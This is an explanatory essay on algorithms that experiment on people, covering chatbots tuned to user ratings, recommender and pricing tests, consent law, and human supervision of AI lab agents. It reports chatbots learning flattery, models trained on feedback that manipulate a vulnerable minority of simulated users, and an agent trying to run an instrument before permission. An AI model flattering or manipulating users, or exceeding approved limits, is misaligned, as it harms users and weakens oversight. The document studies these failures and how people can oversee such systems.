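Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

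More reassuringly, Han and colleagues found no repetitive goodbyes in the version with the smaller weight, and message length barely changed in either version. But the evidence for the gain with the smaller weight is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

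The experiment shows a chatbot adapting to its score, but it doesn't show that users' preferences changed or that hearts are a good target. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but people who already like a chatbot would probably do both. Han and colleagues say they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that it felt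 slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and launched it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

The update combined several changes, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also suspected that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations contributed, but found no evidence that memory broadly increases flattery. The A/B test may have correctly shown that users liked the model in the short term, but it didn't measure whether the model was encouraging them in bad decisions.

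An average can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, only 2% of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A test that reported only average ratings would make this behaviour look like an improvement. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often this happens in real products.

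### Whether clicks reveal preferences or produce them

The best recent field evidence on recommenders comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to watch less. The platform promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed, ranking them higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, these users watched 14.75% more late at night than the control group and used the platform 2.18% more overall. The increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended.

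Luo and colleagues think the campaign uncovered an interest that some users already had. The algorithm had rarely shown these users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they would enjoy them. The campaign made it explore, users responded to the clips, and the algorithm then recommended more content of the same kind. On this account, the platform became better at serving their existing preferences.

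The clips might instead have created some of that interest. Either way, users would click more on celebrity videos, and the algorithm would then show more of them. The lasting increase is good evidence that the campaign changed something, but it doesn't show whether the users wanted these videos before it began.

This ambiguity affects almost any system that treats clicks as ground truth. Clicks are useful because people spend their own time on what they click, and a company can collect millions of clicks without asking anyone to fill in a form. Clicks can also reflect what people like more accurately than what they say they like. But people can only click on what the system shows them, and seeing something repeatedly can change how much they like it. Some people also consider how the algorithm will respond when they choose what to click. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025)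 cites surveys in which users reported making strategic choices about what to watch or read, and models users who ignore recommendations to stop their tastes from drifting. If a user skips a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want 50 more like it, the skip will look like a lack of interest in the log.

An experiment can partly separate the two explanations. Suppose the platform hides cooking videos from a random half of its users for two months, then shows everyone the same ten cooking videos. If both halves click on 10% of them, the earlier exposure probably made little difference. If the users who had seen cooking videos click on 10% and the others on 5%, exposure produced about half of the first group's clicks. The experiment wouldn't show whether the people who acquired the taste are glad they did.

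### Holdouts, surveys and stated wishes

A company can measure the combined effect of many experiments by keeping a random group of users out of all of them for a year or more. This method, called a long-term holdout, can reveal slow effects that two-week tests miss, such as people gradually tiring of a product even though each change to it raised clicks. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that studies of real users often cover short periods and face platform restrictions, while simulations can run as long as researchers like but produce results that depend on the simulations' assumptions.

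Holdouts have limits too. If a holdout contains 10,000 people and 20% are still active after a year, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, so a half-point change could go unnoticed. If researchers do find a difference, they can't tell from it which of several hundred experiments was the cause. People in the holdout may still see posts from friends whose behaviour the experiments have changed, which makes the two groups more alike. The holdout usually keeps an older version of the algorithm, so the comparison measures the effect of later changes, not the effect of having an algorithm at all. A platform could measure that by showing some users random or chronological feeds, but these would also influence what people like.

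A holdout that records only behaviour can show that people watch more, but not whether they are pleased. A survey a week or a month later can measure whether they thought the time was well spent. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But surveys miss the people who have left. If 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and half of the other 400 quit and never answer, satisfaction among those who remain is 75%, compared with 60% in the original group. The company can reduce this error by surveying the people it originally assigned to each version, including those who have stopped using the product, though fewer of those who stopped will reply.

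A third test is to ask users in advance what they want and compare their answers with what the system gives them. This catches some failures that click data misses, such as a feed full of arguments for someone who asked for less politics. But people may give answers that sound respectable, and they can't ask for things they haven't discovered yet. Carroll and colleagues note a similar problem with their own measure, which is based on users' original tastes, because a system that followed it strictly would act to prevent any change in people's preferences.

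Combining the tests helps with cause and effect, but a user's earlier and later answers may still conflict. Suppose a user says in January that she wants to stop watching videos at midnight, but by March she watches until two and says she enjoys it. If people in the holdout still stop at midnight, the platform probably caused the change, but the comparison can't settle which answer to use when judging whether the platform has served her well.

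## Experiments on people who do not know about them

Companies that run A/B tests and holdouts seldom tell users that they are part of an experiment, or which group they are in. In December 2025, many American shoppers learned that the grocery service Instacart had been testing prices on them. Outsiders revealed the tests after running their own experiment to detect them.

### How volunteers found the price tests

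Instacart lists supermarkets' goods online and sends people to collect the orders. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, describes five tests of Instacart's prices in September 2025. In each test, volunteers opened the same store's page at the same time, added the same 18 to 20 items and took screenshots without buying anything.

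The timing was essential because a shopper who sees eggs at $3.99 on Monday and $4.79 on Tuesday can't tell a test from an ordinary price rise. Comparing screens with a few friends doesn't help much. If 8% of shoppers see a lower price and the rest see the standard one, five friends will all see the same price about two times in three. With forty people, that would happen less than 4% of the time.

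The tests involved 437 volunteers, but many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the analysis covers 193. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. Among those items, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13% and reached 23%. One Safeway store in Washington had five prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. At another Safeway, every volunteer could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price varied from $5.29 to $5.59, so some people seemed to be getting a bigger discount.

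The total for a whole basket varied by about 7%, which Groundwork Collaborative converts into $1,200 a year for a household of four. That figure is the difference between a family that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. At a Target store in Ohio, the highest total was 7% above the lowest, but the average volunteer saw a total only about 2% above the lowest. A family that was assigned to a different group each week would pay more on some orders and less on others.

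The investigators also found no meaningful differences by age, income, race, gender or experience with Instacart in who saw higher prices. This fits the company's claim that it assigned shoppers at random, but the sample of 193 people wasn't representative and could not have revealed a small effect.

### What the software decided

In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, a pricing software company. Instacart began offering the software to retailers in 2023, according to CBS News' *Instacart to end AI price tests for retailers following investigation*. The software showed shoppers different prices for the same product and compared how they responded. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3%. It also told retailers that the small price changes gave them "an orthogonal array of data points".

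An orthogonal array is a plan for testing several things at once. Suppose a store wants to test two prices for eggs and two for cereal. It divides shoppers into four equal groups, one for each combination. To measure the effect of the egg price, it compares the two groups with expensive eggs to the two with cheap eggs. Half of the shoppers in each pair of groups saw the higher cereal price, so the effect of the cereal price cancels out. With seven products at two prices each, there are 128 combinations, but eight well-chosen groups are enough to estimate all seven effects, provided that the price of one product doesn't change how shoppers react to another's.

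Instacart may have used the phrase loosely, but the volunteers' results suggest that shoppers were grouped in some such way. At a Target in Minnesota, nearly all the volunteers fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same list of prices. If the software had drawn a price separately for each item and shopper, a few dozen people would rarely have had matching lists.

Instacart told the investigators that only ten retail partners ran price tests, and that retailers "set and control their prices on Instacart". On this account, the retailers decided whether to run tests and what to charge afterwards, and the software assigned the test prices to shoppers. The exception was Target, which said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own mark-up and had been testing how large the mark-up should be.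 For Target's products, Instacart therefore also decided whether to run tests and what to charge.

None of this shows whether a person or the software used the results to set the next prices, and shoppers would have seen the same prices either way. Eversight was running a very large A/B test if a manager at each chain read the results and then set the prices, but a closed loop if the software changed them itself.

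### What shoppers were told, and the withdrawal

Instacart wrote on its page for retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", but some shoppers could have read a notice. New York requires online sellers to disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price. Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that some store pages carried this disclosure with a note that certain prices and fees "may vary based on randomized tests". Shoppers who read the note would have learned that tests existed, but not which prices were being tested.

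Instacart defended the tests as short and random, and said that they never used personal data or shopping behaviour. But Groundwork Collaborative found that the company had advertised the ability to use age, household income and purchase history in experiments, and Instacart said that consumer brands may use behavioural data for their discounts. That ability isn't evidence that Instacart used such data in the price tests, and the volunteers' results show no sign that it did.

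On 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the investigation appeared, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately. It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. Retailers may still vary prices from store to store, and personal promotions continue. A chain could therefore run a price experiment by charging more at a random half of its stores. Volunteers who all opened the same store's page would not detect it.

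### The federal inquiry

Reuters had reported on 17 December that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had sent Instacart a formal demand for information about Eversight. The agency wouldn't confirm an investigation but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read. Instacart replied that it knew of no pending FTC investigation, according to SFist's *SF-Based Instacart Now Under FTC Investigation Over Their AI Price-Adjusting Tool* (2025). SFist later corrected that story to say that the agency had only made inquiries. Instacart agreed that month to pay $60 million to settle a separate case about delivery fees and subscriptions.

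The FTC has announced no charges over the price tests. It has since begun examining personalised pricing across several industries. In August 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies may break the law if they use personal data to set someone's price without saying so. On 28 October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices or pay. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains that the orders are compulsory but belong to a market study and don't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The companies have 45 days to reply, so most answers are due in mid-December.

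The FTC asked for every A/B test of these practices going back to 2021, before Instacart bought Eversight, but the request covers only practices that use personal data. Instacart told the Associated Press that it doesn't use personal information to set prices (*FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If that is correct, its random tests may fall outside the request. The day after the FTC issued the orders, DoorDash, another of the nine companies, announced an agreement to buy Instacart for about $17 billion.

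In January 2026 the New York attorney general, Letitia James, demanded that Instacart explain how it chose which customers to include in its experiments. She also said that Instacart's notices might not be clear enough under state law.

### When people write the experiment down

The best-known dispute about an undisclosed online experiment concerns one designed entirely by people. In January 2012 Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Adam Kramer, a researcher at the company, and two academic colleagues published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

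"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" tested whether Facebook users who see fewer cheerful posts from their friends write less cheerfully themselves. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10 to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded. For another group, negative posts were left out in the same way. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts regardless of content.

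Users who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand than their control group, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny, and the word counts did not measure how people felt.

According to the paper, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. Many readers found this absurd, since nobody who accepts such a policy is told about a particular study, its risks or how to leave it. The journal then published an expression of concern that the experiment may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. Cornell University, where the other two researchers had worked, had decided its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes.

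Critics could make these objections because the researchers had written down their hypothesis, the rule for leaving out posts, the outcome and the length of the study. Anyone who thought it wrong to make a feed gloomier could point to the line in the design that called for it.

Suppose that Facebook had used a bandit algorithm to choose which posts to leave out in order to keep people on the site. The algorithm might find that some users scroll for longer when they see fewer cheerful posts, and start removing those posts. These users would experience much the same thing as those in the 2012 study, but no document would mention emotion. To discover this, an analyst would have to think of classifying the missing posts by mood and comparing them across users. The algorithm could also change what people want to see, as the recommenders in earlier simulations did, and no researcher would have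 considered that risk for the particular users it affected.

An ethics board would have trouble reviewing the bandit version too. It could approve the objective and the limits, such as a maximum share of posts the algorithm may remove, but it could not weigh the risk of each trial because the trials wouldn't exist yet. The experiment would also have no final week after which participants could be told what had happened. Responsibility would be harder to assign as well. Kramer apologised publicly for the anxiety the study had caused and explained why his team had run it. The engineers in the bandit version would have built and launched a system that made some people's feeds sadder, but they could truthfully say that none of them had decided to do that.

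### Consent and who bears the cost

Medical researchers ask for consent partly because participants bear risks for other people's benefit. They also generally assign patients to treatments at random only if experts are unsure which is better. This condition, called equipoise, means that nobody knowingly gives a patient the worse option.

A price test cannot meet that condition from the shopper's side. A store may not know whether eggs will earn it more at $3.99 or $4.79, but every shopper knows that $4.79 is worse for her. Shoppers who buy at $4.79 pay more so that the store can learn from the test, perhaps to charge them more later. Instacart said the purpose was to help retailers find the products where lower prices would matter most to customers, but a test can support either use. After the withdrawal, Groundwork's director said that companies shouldn't need public outcry to stop them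 treating consumers "like lab rats" (Groundwork Collaborative, *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments*, 2025).

A store doesn't need anyone's consent to raise the price of eggs for everybody. Suppose it has 10,000 egg buyers a week and is considering an increase of 80 cents. Charging all of them the higher price for a week costs them $8,000. Testing it on 1,000 of them costs those buyers $800, and if sales fall, the store may drop the idea. It seems odd to require consent only for the test, which costs buyers less and is more informative.

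Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, and her colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they find both policies acceptable. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital wants to prevent infections from a common procedure. It can print safety instructions on doctors' badges, put them on posters, or randomly assign patients to one or the other and adopt whichever works better. Participants commonly accepted either measure for everyone but judged the comparison inappropriate, even when they had no reason to prefer one measure. Educated participants and relevant professionals reacted the same way.

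Some participants seemed to believe that a policy needs consent if it applies to half a group but not if it applies to everyone. Others seemed to assume that experts already know what works. Neither belief is a good reason to prefer the untested policy, and neither fully explained the effect.

By contrast, Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found in *Critical Condition* (2020) that people dislike a corporate experiment only about as much as they dislike its worst condition. This may explain the anger at Instacart better than a general dislike of experiments does. Neither the badge nor the poster in the hospital scenario harms anyone, but the worst condition in the price test is paying more than the next customer for the same eggs, which many people would find unfair even outside an experiment.

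The argument from untested change also depends on the test ending. In the hospital, everyone eventually gets the better measure, including future patients like those who got the worse one. A bandit that keeps exploring may give the worse option to fewer people each day than an even split would, but somebody always gets it. With hundreds of products, the same person can also be in hundreds of trials at once. An algorithm that raised prices mainly on necessities could harm a family considerably through changes that each look negligible.

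Asking for consent before each trial would make most online testing unworkable, and a shopper who knows a price is a test may refresh the page until it falls. A general notice and a way to opt out would avoid both problems. People who opt out may differ from those who stay, so the results would apply less well to customers as a whole. That is a modest drawback for a shop, and medical researchers have long accepted the same one.

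### What the law covers

Hardly any of the relevant laws mention continuous experimentation. The table shows how the main ones would probably treat an algorithm that keeps testing prices or content on the public.

| Rule | How it treats the algorithm |
| --- | --- |
| US rules on human subjects | usually neither an experiment nor a decision |
| EU AI Act, real-world testing | an experiment only before release, and only in listed fields |
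| EU AI Act, human oversight | a system in use, in listed fields |
| EU data protection law | a decision, if it affects someone significantly |
| EU rules on recommender systems | neither, but large platforms must explain it |
| US state pricing laws | a pricing decision, if it uses personal data |

The main US rules on human-subject research, known as the Common Rule, require review by an ethics board and usually informed consent. They cover research that the federal government conducts or funds, so a company that experiments on its customers with its own money is normally outside them. Companies that test drugs or medical devices must follow similar rules from the Food and Drug Administration. Maryland extends the federal standards to all human-subject research in the state, and the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued in 2014 that Maryland's law covered Facebook's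 study.

The Common Rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A bandit that compares two checkout pages isn't designed to do that, so it probably wouldn't count as research even at a federally funded university. Facebook's study fits the definition better because the researchers wanted to learn something about people in general and published their results. A company that keeps its results private is less likely to fall under the rules, which is a poor incentive because it discourages publication.

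The EU's AI Act regulates one kind of experiment, the testing of "high-risk" systems on people before release. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority, obtain the participants' informed consent and be able to reverse the system's decisions. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. The consent requirement has exceptions for law enforcement. The Act describes such testing as temporary, so these provisions don't cover a released system that keeps experimenting on its users.

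After release, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply instead. People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, but they don't have to approve each trial. If the system keeps learning, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become the data for later decisions, the loop that distorted the patrol records in predictive policing. High-risk uses include recruiting and managing workers, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, but not setting grocery prices or running news feeds. An algorithm that tests which job offers couriers will accept could therefore be high-risk, but one that tests prices on the couriers' customers is not.

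The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm has applied to every kind of AI system since February 2025, so it could cover an algorithm that discovers such a technique by trial and error.

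Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if it needs to for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to review the decision. Changing the price of a box of eggs by a few cents would hardly count as a significant effect. Refusing someone credit would, and the earlier example of a shop that stopped offering instalments to older customers comes close. A reviewer could make the offer to one customer who complains, but this wouldn't help the others, who don't know that the offer exists. Because each review covers one person, it can also miss an experiment's effects, which often become visible only when someone compares many people.

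EU consumer law separately requires online sellers to tell customers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. A price drawn at random isn't personalised in that sense, so this rule probably wouldn't require sellers to disclose tests like Instacart's.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, assess the risks of their systems and, if regulators ask, explain how they design and test their algorithms. Regulators could therefore ask how a bandit algorithm explores. The Act doesn't require platforms to tell users that their feeds are part of a test.

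### Why random tests escape the pricing laws

American states have moved faster than Congress on pricing. The Associated Press reports that legislators in at least 30 states considered bills related to pricing in 2026. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* lists new disclosure requirements in New York, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey. New York's notice reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative points out that the notice doesn't include which data the seller used or whether the price went up as a result.

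The FTC's proposed statement would require those details about the data, but it too concerns personal data. The agency's reasoning, however, also applies to random price tests. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* quotes its premise that shoppers generally expect to see the same price as any other customer at the same place and time. A random price test violates that expectation just as much as a personalised price does, and a shopper given the $4.79 price at random is no better off than one given it because of her data.

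There is still a reason to treat personalised prices more strictly, since sellers can use them to systematically charge more to people who are desperate or can't shop elsewhere, while random assignment spreads the higher prices evenly. But the laws treat the two practices as more separate than they are. A store can run a random test, learn that late-night shoppers rarely react to higher prices, and then charge them more. New York's rule would apply at most to the higher late-night prices, not to the test that made them possible.

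A bandit algorithm makes it harder to distinguish price experiments from personalised pricing because it learns and sets prices at the same time. The FTC's October orders count a person's reactions to prices as personal information. If the algorithm uses one shopper's reactions to set her next price, that looks like personalised pricing. If it pools everyone's reactions and then picks each price at random, favouring prices that earn more, it is less clear whether that counts as personalised pricing.

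Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in July 2027, includes a notice that personal data "increased" the price. Somebody therefore has to know what the price would have been without that data, but a shop where an algorithm is always testing several prices may have no standard price for comparison.

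## How people can supervise an automated experimenter

A person would have needed 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, to spend one minute reviewing each of the 36,000 protein mixtures that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo's laboratory. The largest round had 146 plates of 78 mixtures, so reviewing that round alone would have delayed the robots' work by nearly five weeks.

Reviewing whole plates is quicker than reviewing each mixture. At ten minutes a plate, one person could check all 580 plates in about 97 hours. They might catch an error that spoils a whole plate, such as the faulty unit conversion that left wells nearly empty, but they would not check most of the individual mixtures.

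Since nobody can approve every trial, people have to supervise the campaign as a whole. They can set limits before it starts, keep certain decisions for themselves while it runs, and examine the record afterwards.

### Limits set before the campaign

Before a campaign, people choose the objective, the search space and the budget. If a chemist knows that her reaction is dangerous above 100 °C, she can leave higher temperatures out of the search space. But often nobody knows where the danger starts, and the best settings may be close to that point.

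Safe Bayesian optimisation is meant for this situation. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known version, SafeOpt. The paper deals with quantities that must stay above a minimum, such as a patient's comfort during electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, but the method works the same way for quantities that must stay below a maximum.

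Suppose the chemist's reaction runs in a sealed vessel with a limit of 5 bar. A Gaussian process predicts a range of likely pressures at each temperature. The software may run the reaction at a temperature only if the top of that range is below 5 bar.

| Temperature | Prediction before the run at 90 °C | Allowed? | Prediction after it | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 °C | 3.3 ± 0.2 bar | yes | 3.3 ± 0.2 bar | yes |
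| 90 °C | 4.0 ± 0.8 bar | yes, at most 4.8 | 3.9 ± 0.2 bar | yes |
| 100 °C | 4.6 ± 0.9 bar | no, up to 5.5 | 4.4 ± 0.5 bar | yes, at most 4.9 |
| 110 °C | 5.1 ± 1.3 bar | no, up to 6.4 | 5.0 ± 1.0 bar | no, up to 6.0 |

At first the software can't run 100 °C, even though it predicts a pressure of 4.6 bar there, because the true pressure could be 5.5 bar. The run at 90 °C narrows the range of possible pressures at 100 °C enough to allow it. SafeOpt looks for permitted settings that might be the best or whose results might make more settings permissible. It runs the one whose result is most uncertain, so it sometimes uses a run only to expand the permitted range.

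SafeOpt can't start until a person supplies at least one setting known to be safe. Sui and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the whole campaign stays within the safety limit with a probability the user chooses, such as 99%. They also prove that SafeOpt eventually finds nearly the best setting it can reach by safe steps. It won't find a better setting if reaching it requires testing unsafe ones.

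### When the uncertainty is wrong

The method's safety depends on how accurate the uncertainty figures are. Suppose the ± 0.8 bar at 90 °C is two standard deviations of a bell curve. The chance of exceeding 5 bar is then about 0.6%, but if the true uncertainty is twice as large, the chance is about 11%. Over ten runs this close to the limit, with independent errors, that doubling raises the chance of at least one breach from 6% to 67%.

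Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined how engineers use SafeOpt. SafeOpt's safety proof requires multiplying the uncertainty by a specific factor that grows during the campaign. As far as they know, every earlier implementation used a rule of thumb instead, usually two standard deviations. The safety guarantee then no longer holds, and in their simulations the true values sometimes fell well outside the predicted range, even in fairly easy cases.

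They also found a practical problem with the proof. To calculate the correct multiplier, someone has to set an upper bound on the true curve's complexity, measured by a quantity called the RKHS norm. Engineers have no reliable way to derive that bound from what they know about their equipment. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the fuller study behind this work, shows that if the bound is too low, the algorithm can breach the limit, and if it is far too high, the predicted ranges become so wide that the algorithm can't certify any new settings and gets stuck.

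The model that missed the narrow yield peak at 70 °C had assumed too smooth a curve. The chemist lost a good recipe, but the same mistake in a model of pressure could burst the vessel.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant that ignores the model's uncertainty when it decides what is safe. It uses a limit on how steeply the quantity can change, together with a limit on measurement error. Suppose the gauge shows 4.0 bar at 90 °C and is wrong by at most 0.1 bar, and the pressure can't rise by more than 0.06 bar per degree. Then

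```
4.0 + 0.1 + 0.06 × 15 = 5.0 bar
```

and the software may run any temperature up to 105 °C. The guarantee still fails if the steepness figure is wrong, for example because a second reaction starts at 102 °C and releases gas. But an engineer can work out the figure from physics or a detailed simulation, and a colleague who has never studied Gaussian processes can dispute it. That makes it a much better thing to put in front of a reviewer. The vessel should also have a relief valve, which works whether or not anyone got the numbers right.

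### Permission while the campaign runs

Numerical limits suit settings such as temperature, but an AI agent can also take many other kinds of action, such as starting an instrument, repeating a measurement or discarding a sample. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Toronto that lets an agent propose any action but carries out only those within limits that a person has approved.

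In one test, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 searched for the best way to make a dye. It proposed trying six oxidisers at four strengths each, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the 28 samples. The agent then used an instrument that separates each sample into its components and weighs their molecules.

| What the agent could do alone | What needed a person |
| --- | --- |
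| choose the next sample to measure | approving the objective, instrument method, budget and list of samples |
| send measurements to the instrument's queue | switching on the agent's access |
| interpret the results and flag failed samples | changing the approved limits |
| rank the oxidising agents | preparing the samples |

The researcher approved the limits once and didn't have to approve each measurement. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted nearly eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

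The agent's ranking of the oxidants matched one from scripted peak integration, a conventional calculation of the size of each signal. Potassium permanganate produced by far the most dye. The best samples from the next three produced 6.8 to 8.2% as much as that by the agent's figures, and 7.4 to 8.2% in a separate analysis with the instrument maker's software. Those three are too close to rank. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye.

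The agreement between the two analyses is good evidence that the agent read the data correctly, though the winning condition was obvious. It isn't independent confirmation of the chemistry, because both analyses used the same measurements and each condition had only one sample. If someone had pipetted the wrong amount into a well, both analyses would have the same error.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main record. Only one was an attempt to use the instrument without permission. The agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its access, then posted the request for the researcher to see. The rest were routine conflicts, such as submitting a sample that was already in the queue. The trial shows that the checks work on an agent that makes ordinary mistakes, but it hardly tested them against one that persistently tries to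 exceed its limits.

A researcher got around the approval process about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, raising the limit from 20 measurements to 30 in order to measure every sample. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the database without formal approval. The change was reasonable, but a limit that people can alter this way offers less protection than it appears to. Liu and colleagues report this as a flaw.

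They also did not test the emergency stop during the campaign. In their review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A laboratory can test its button by pressing it during a harmless run and checking what happens to samples already in the machine.

### How the budget changes the search

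The Toronto researcher had every sample measured, so the campaign couldn't show how well the agent chooses samples when measurements are scarce. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards with 23 simulated campaigns, in which the agent requested samples and received their stored results.

When limited to one or two measurements, the agent never identified the best sample. It succeeded in two of three campaigns with four measurements, and in every campaign with eight or more. It typically reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement, compared with 14.5 on average for a random order. But a random order is a weak baseline, and nobody compared the agent with Bayesian optimisation or a simple fixed plan.

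Surprisingly, when the agent had the largest budget, enough for all 28 measurements, it worked through the plate in sequence and didn't reach the best sample until the 21st measurement. This was a single campaign and may not be typical, but it suggests that a generous budget can change an agent's strategy as well as how long it runs. A researcher who might need to stop early should tell the agent whether she wants the best sample quickly or a complete survey.

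### Software that suggests when a person should step in

In Toronto, a person could step in at any time but had to notice when that was needed. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, an "AI advisor" monitors the campaign and alerts people when they might want to change course. Dai, Chan and colleagues used it to improve a plastic that conducts both ions and electrons and could be useful in medical sensors (*Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, 2025).

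Their robotic laboratory coated surfaces with the plastic, built transistors from the coatings and measured how well they conducted. It could vary the coating speed, the temperature, the concentration of the solution and the width of tiny grooves in the surface, which gave 4,320 combinations. After 21 starting experiments, Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process chose the later ones.

Results improved for 12 trials and then stalled. The advisor flagged the decline, compared several prediction models on the data so far, and recommended a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It also estimated which settings mattered most. The researchers changed the model and narrowed the search space. About 20 trials later, the laboratory made its best coating, which scored about 30% higher than the best one found with the Gaussian process. The campaign took 64 trials.

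Dai and colleagues also ran more trials with the original model, and those results kept declining. This supports their decision to switch, but the evidence comes from one campaign on one material, and luck could explain some of the difference.

The advisor works from the score, so it can detect a stalled search but not a misleading score. If longer incubation had raised some yields in the protein project, an advisor that tracked only yields would have had no basis for alerting anyone.

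The AI advisor also leaves the decision to people. Henry Chan, one of the project's leaders, says the interaction is still "mostly one-way" (Dailing, *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*, University of Chicago news article, 2025). He wants later versions to learn from what the researchers decide. That could make the suggestions more useful, but an advisor that learns to imitate its users may also stop flagging problems they tend to overlook.

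### Reading the record afterwards

A log of settings and results shows what a system did, but usually not why, or who decided it. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues kept the complete conversations between one scientist and a team of AI agents, then traced who had proposed, made and corrected each decision.

The team used a very bright X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In three sessions with more than 50 active hours, they mapped how tiny particles line up in thin films. A lead agent took instructions from the scientist and passed tasks to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the scattered X-rays, chose where to aim next and drew live plots. The ranges below cover the three sessions.

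| | Scientist | Lead agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the text | under 1% | 74–86% |
| Ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% |
| Decisions made | 31–38% | 53–58% |

The scientist wrote very little but made about a third of the decisions. Between 44 and 52% of all decisions used an idea or evidence from another participant. The scientist's ideas were more likely than the agents' to lead to a change in the code.

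The lead agent introduced 45 to 61% of the corrected errors and caught 41 to 48%. In 59 to 68% of corrections, more than one participant was involved in introducing, catching or fixing the error. The scientist also made mistakes, such as giving the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and agents found both.

One correction shows how a person can catch an error that checking the settings would not reveal. The scientist wanted the software to be able to move the X-ray beam in steps as small as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist noticed on the plot that all the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, so the setting was having no effect. An agent then found and fixed the fault in the code.

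These percentages describe one scientist using one set of agents at one instrument. Even within the study, the scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. Another scientist, or a less visual kind of experiment, could produce quite different figures. The study is more useful for showing that such an audit is possible than for estimating how much people contribute.

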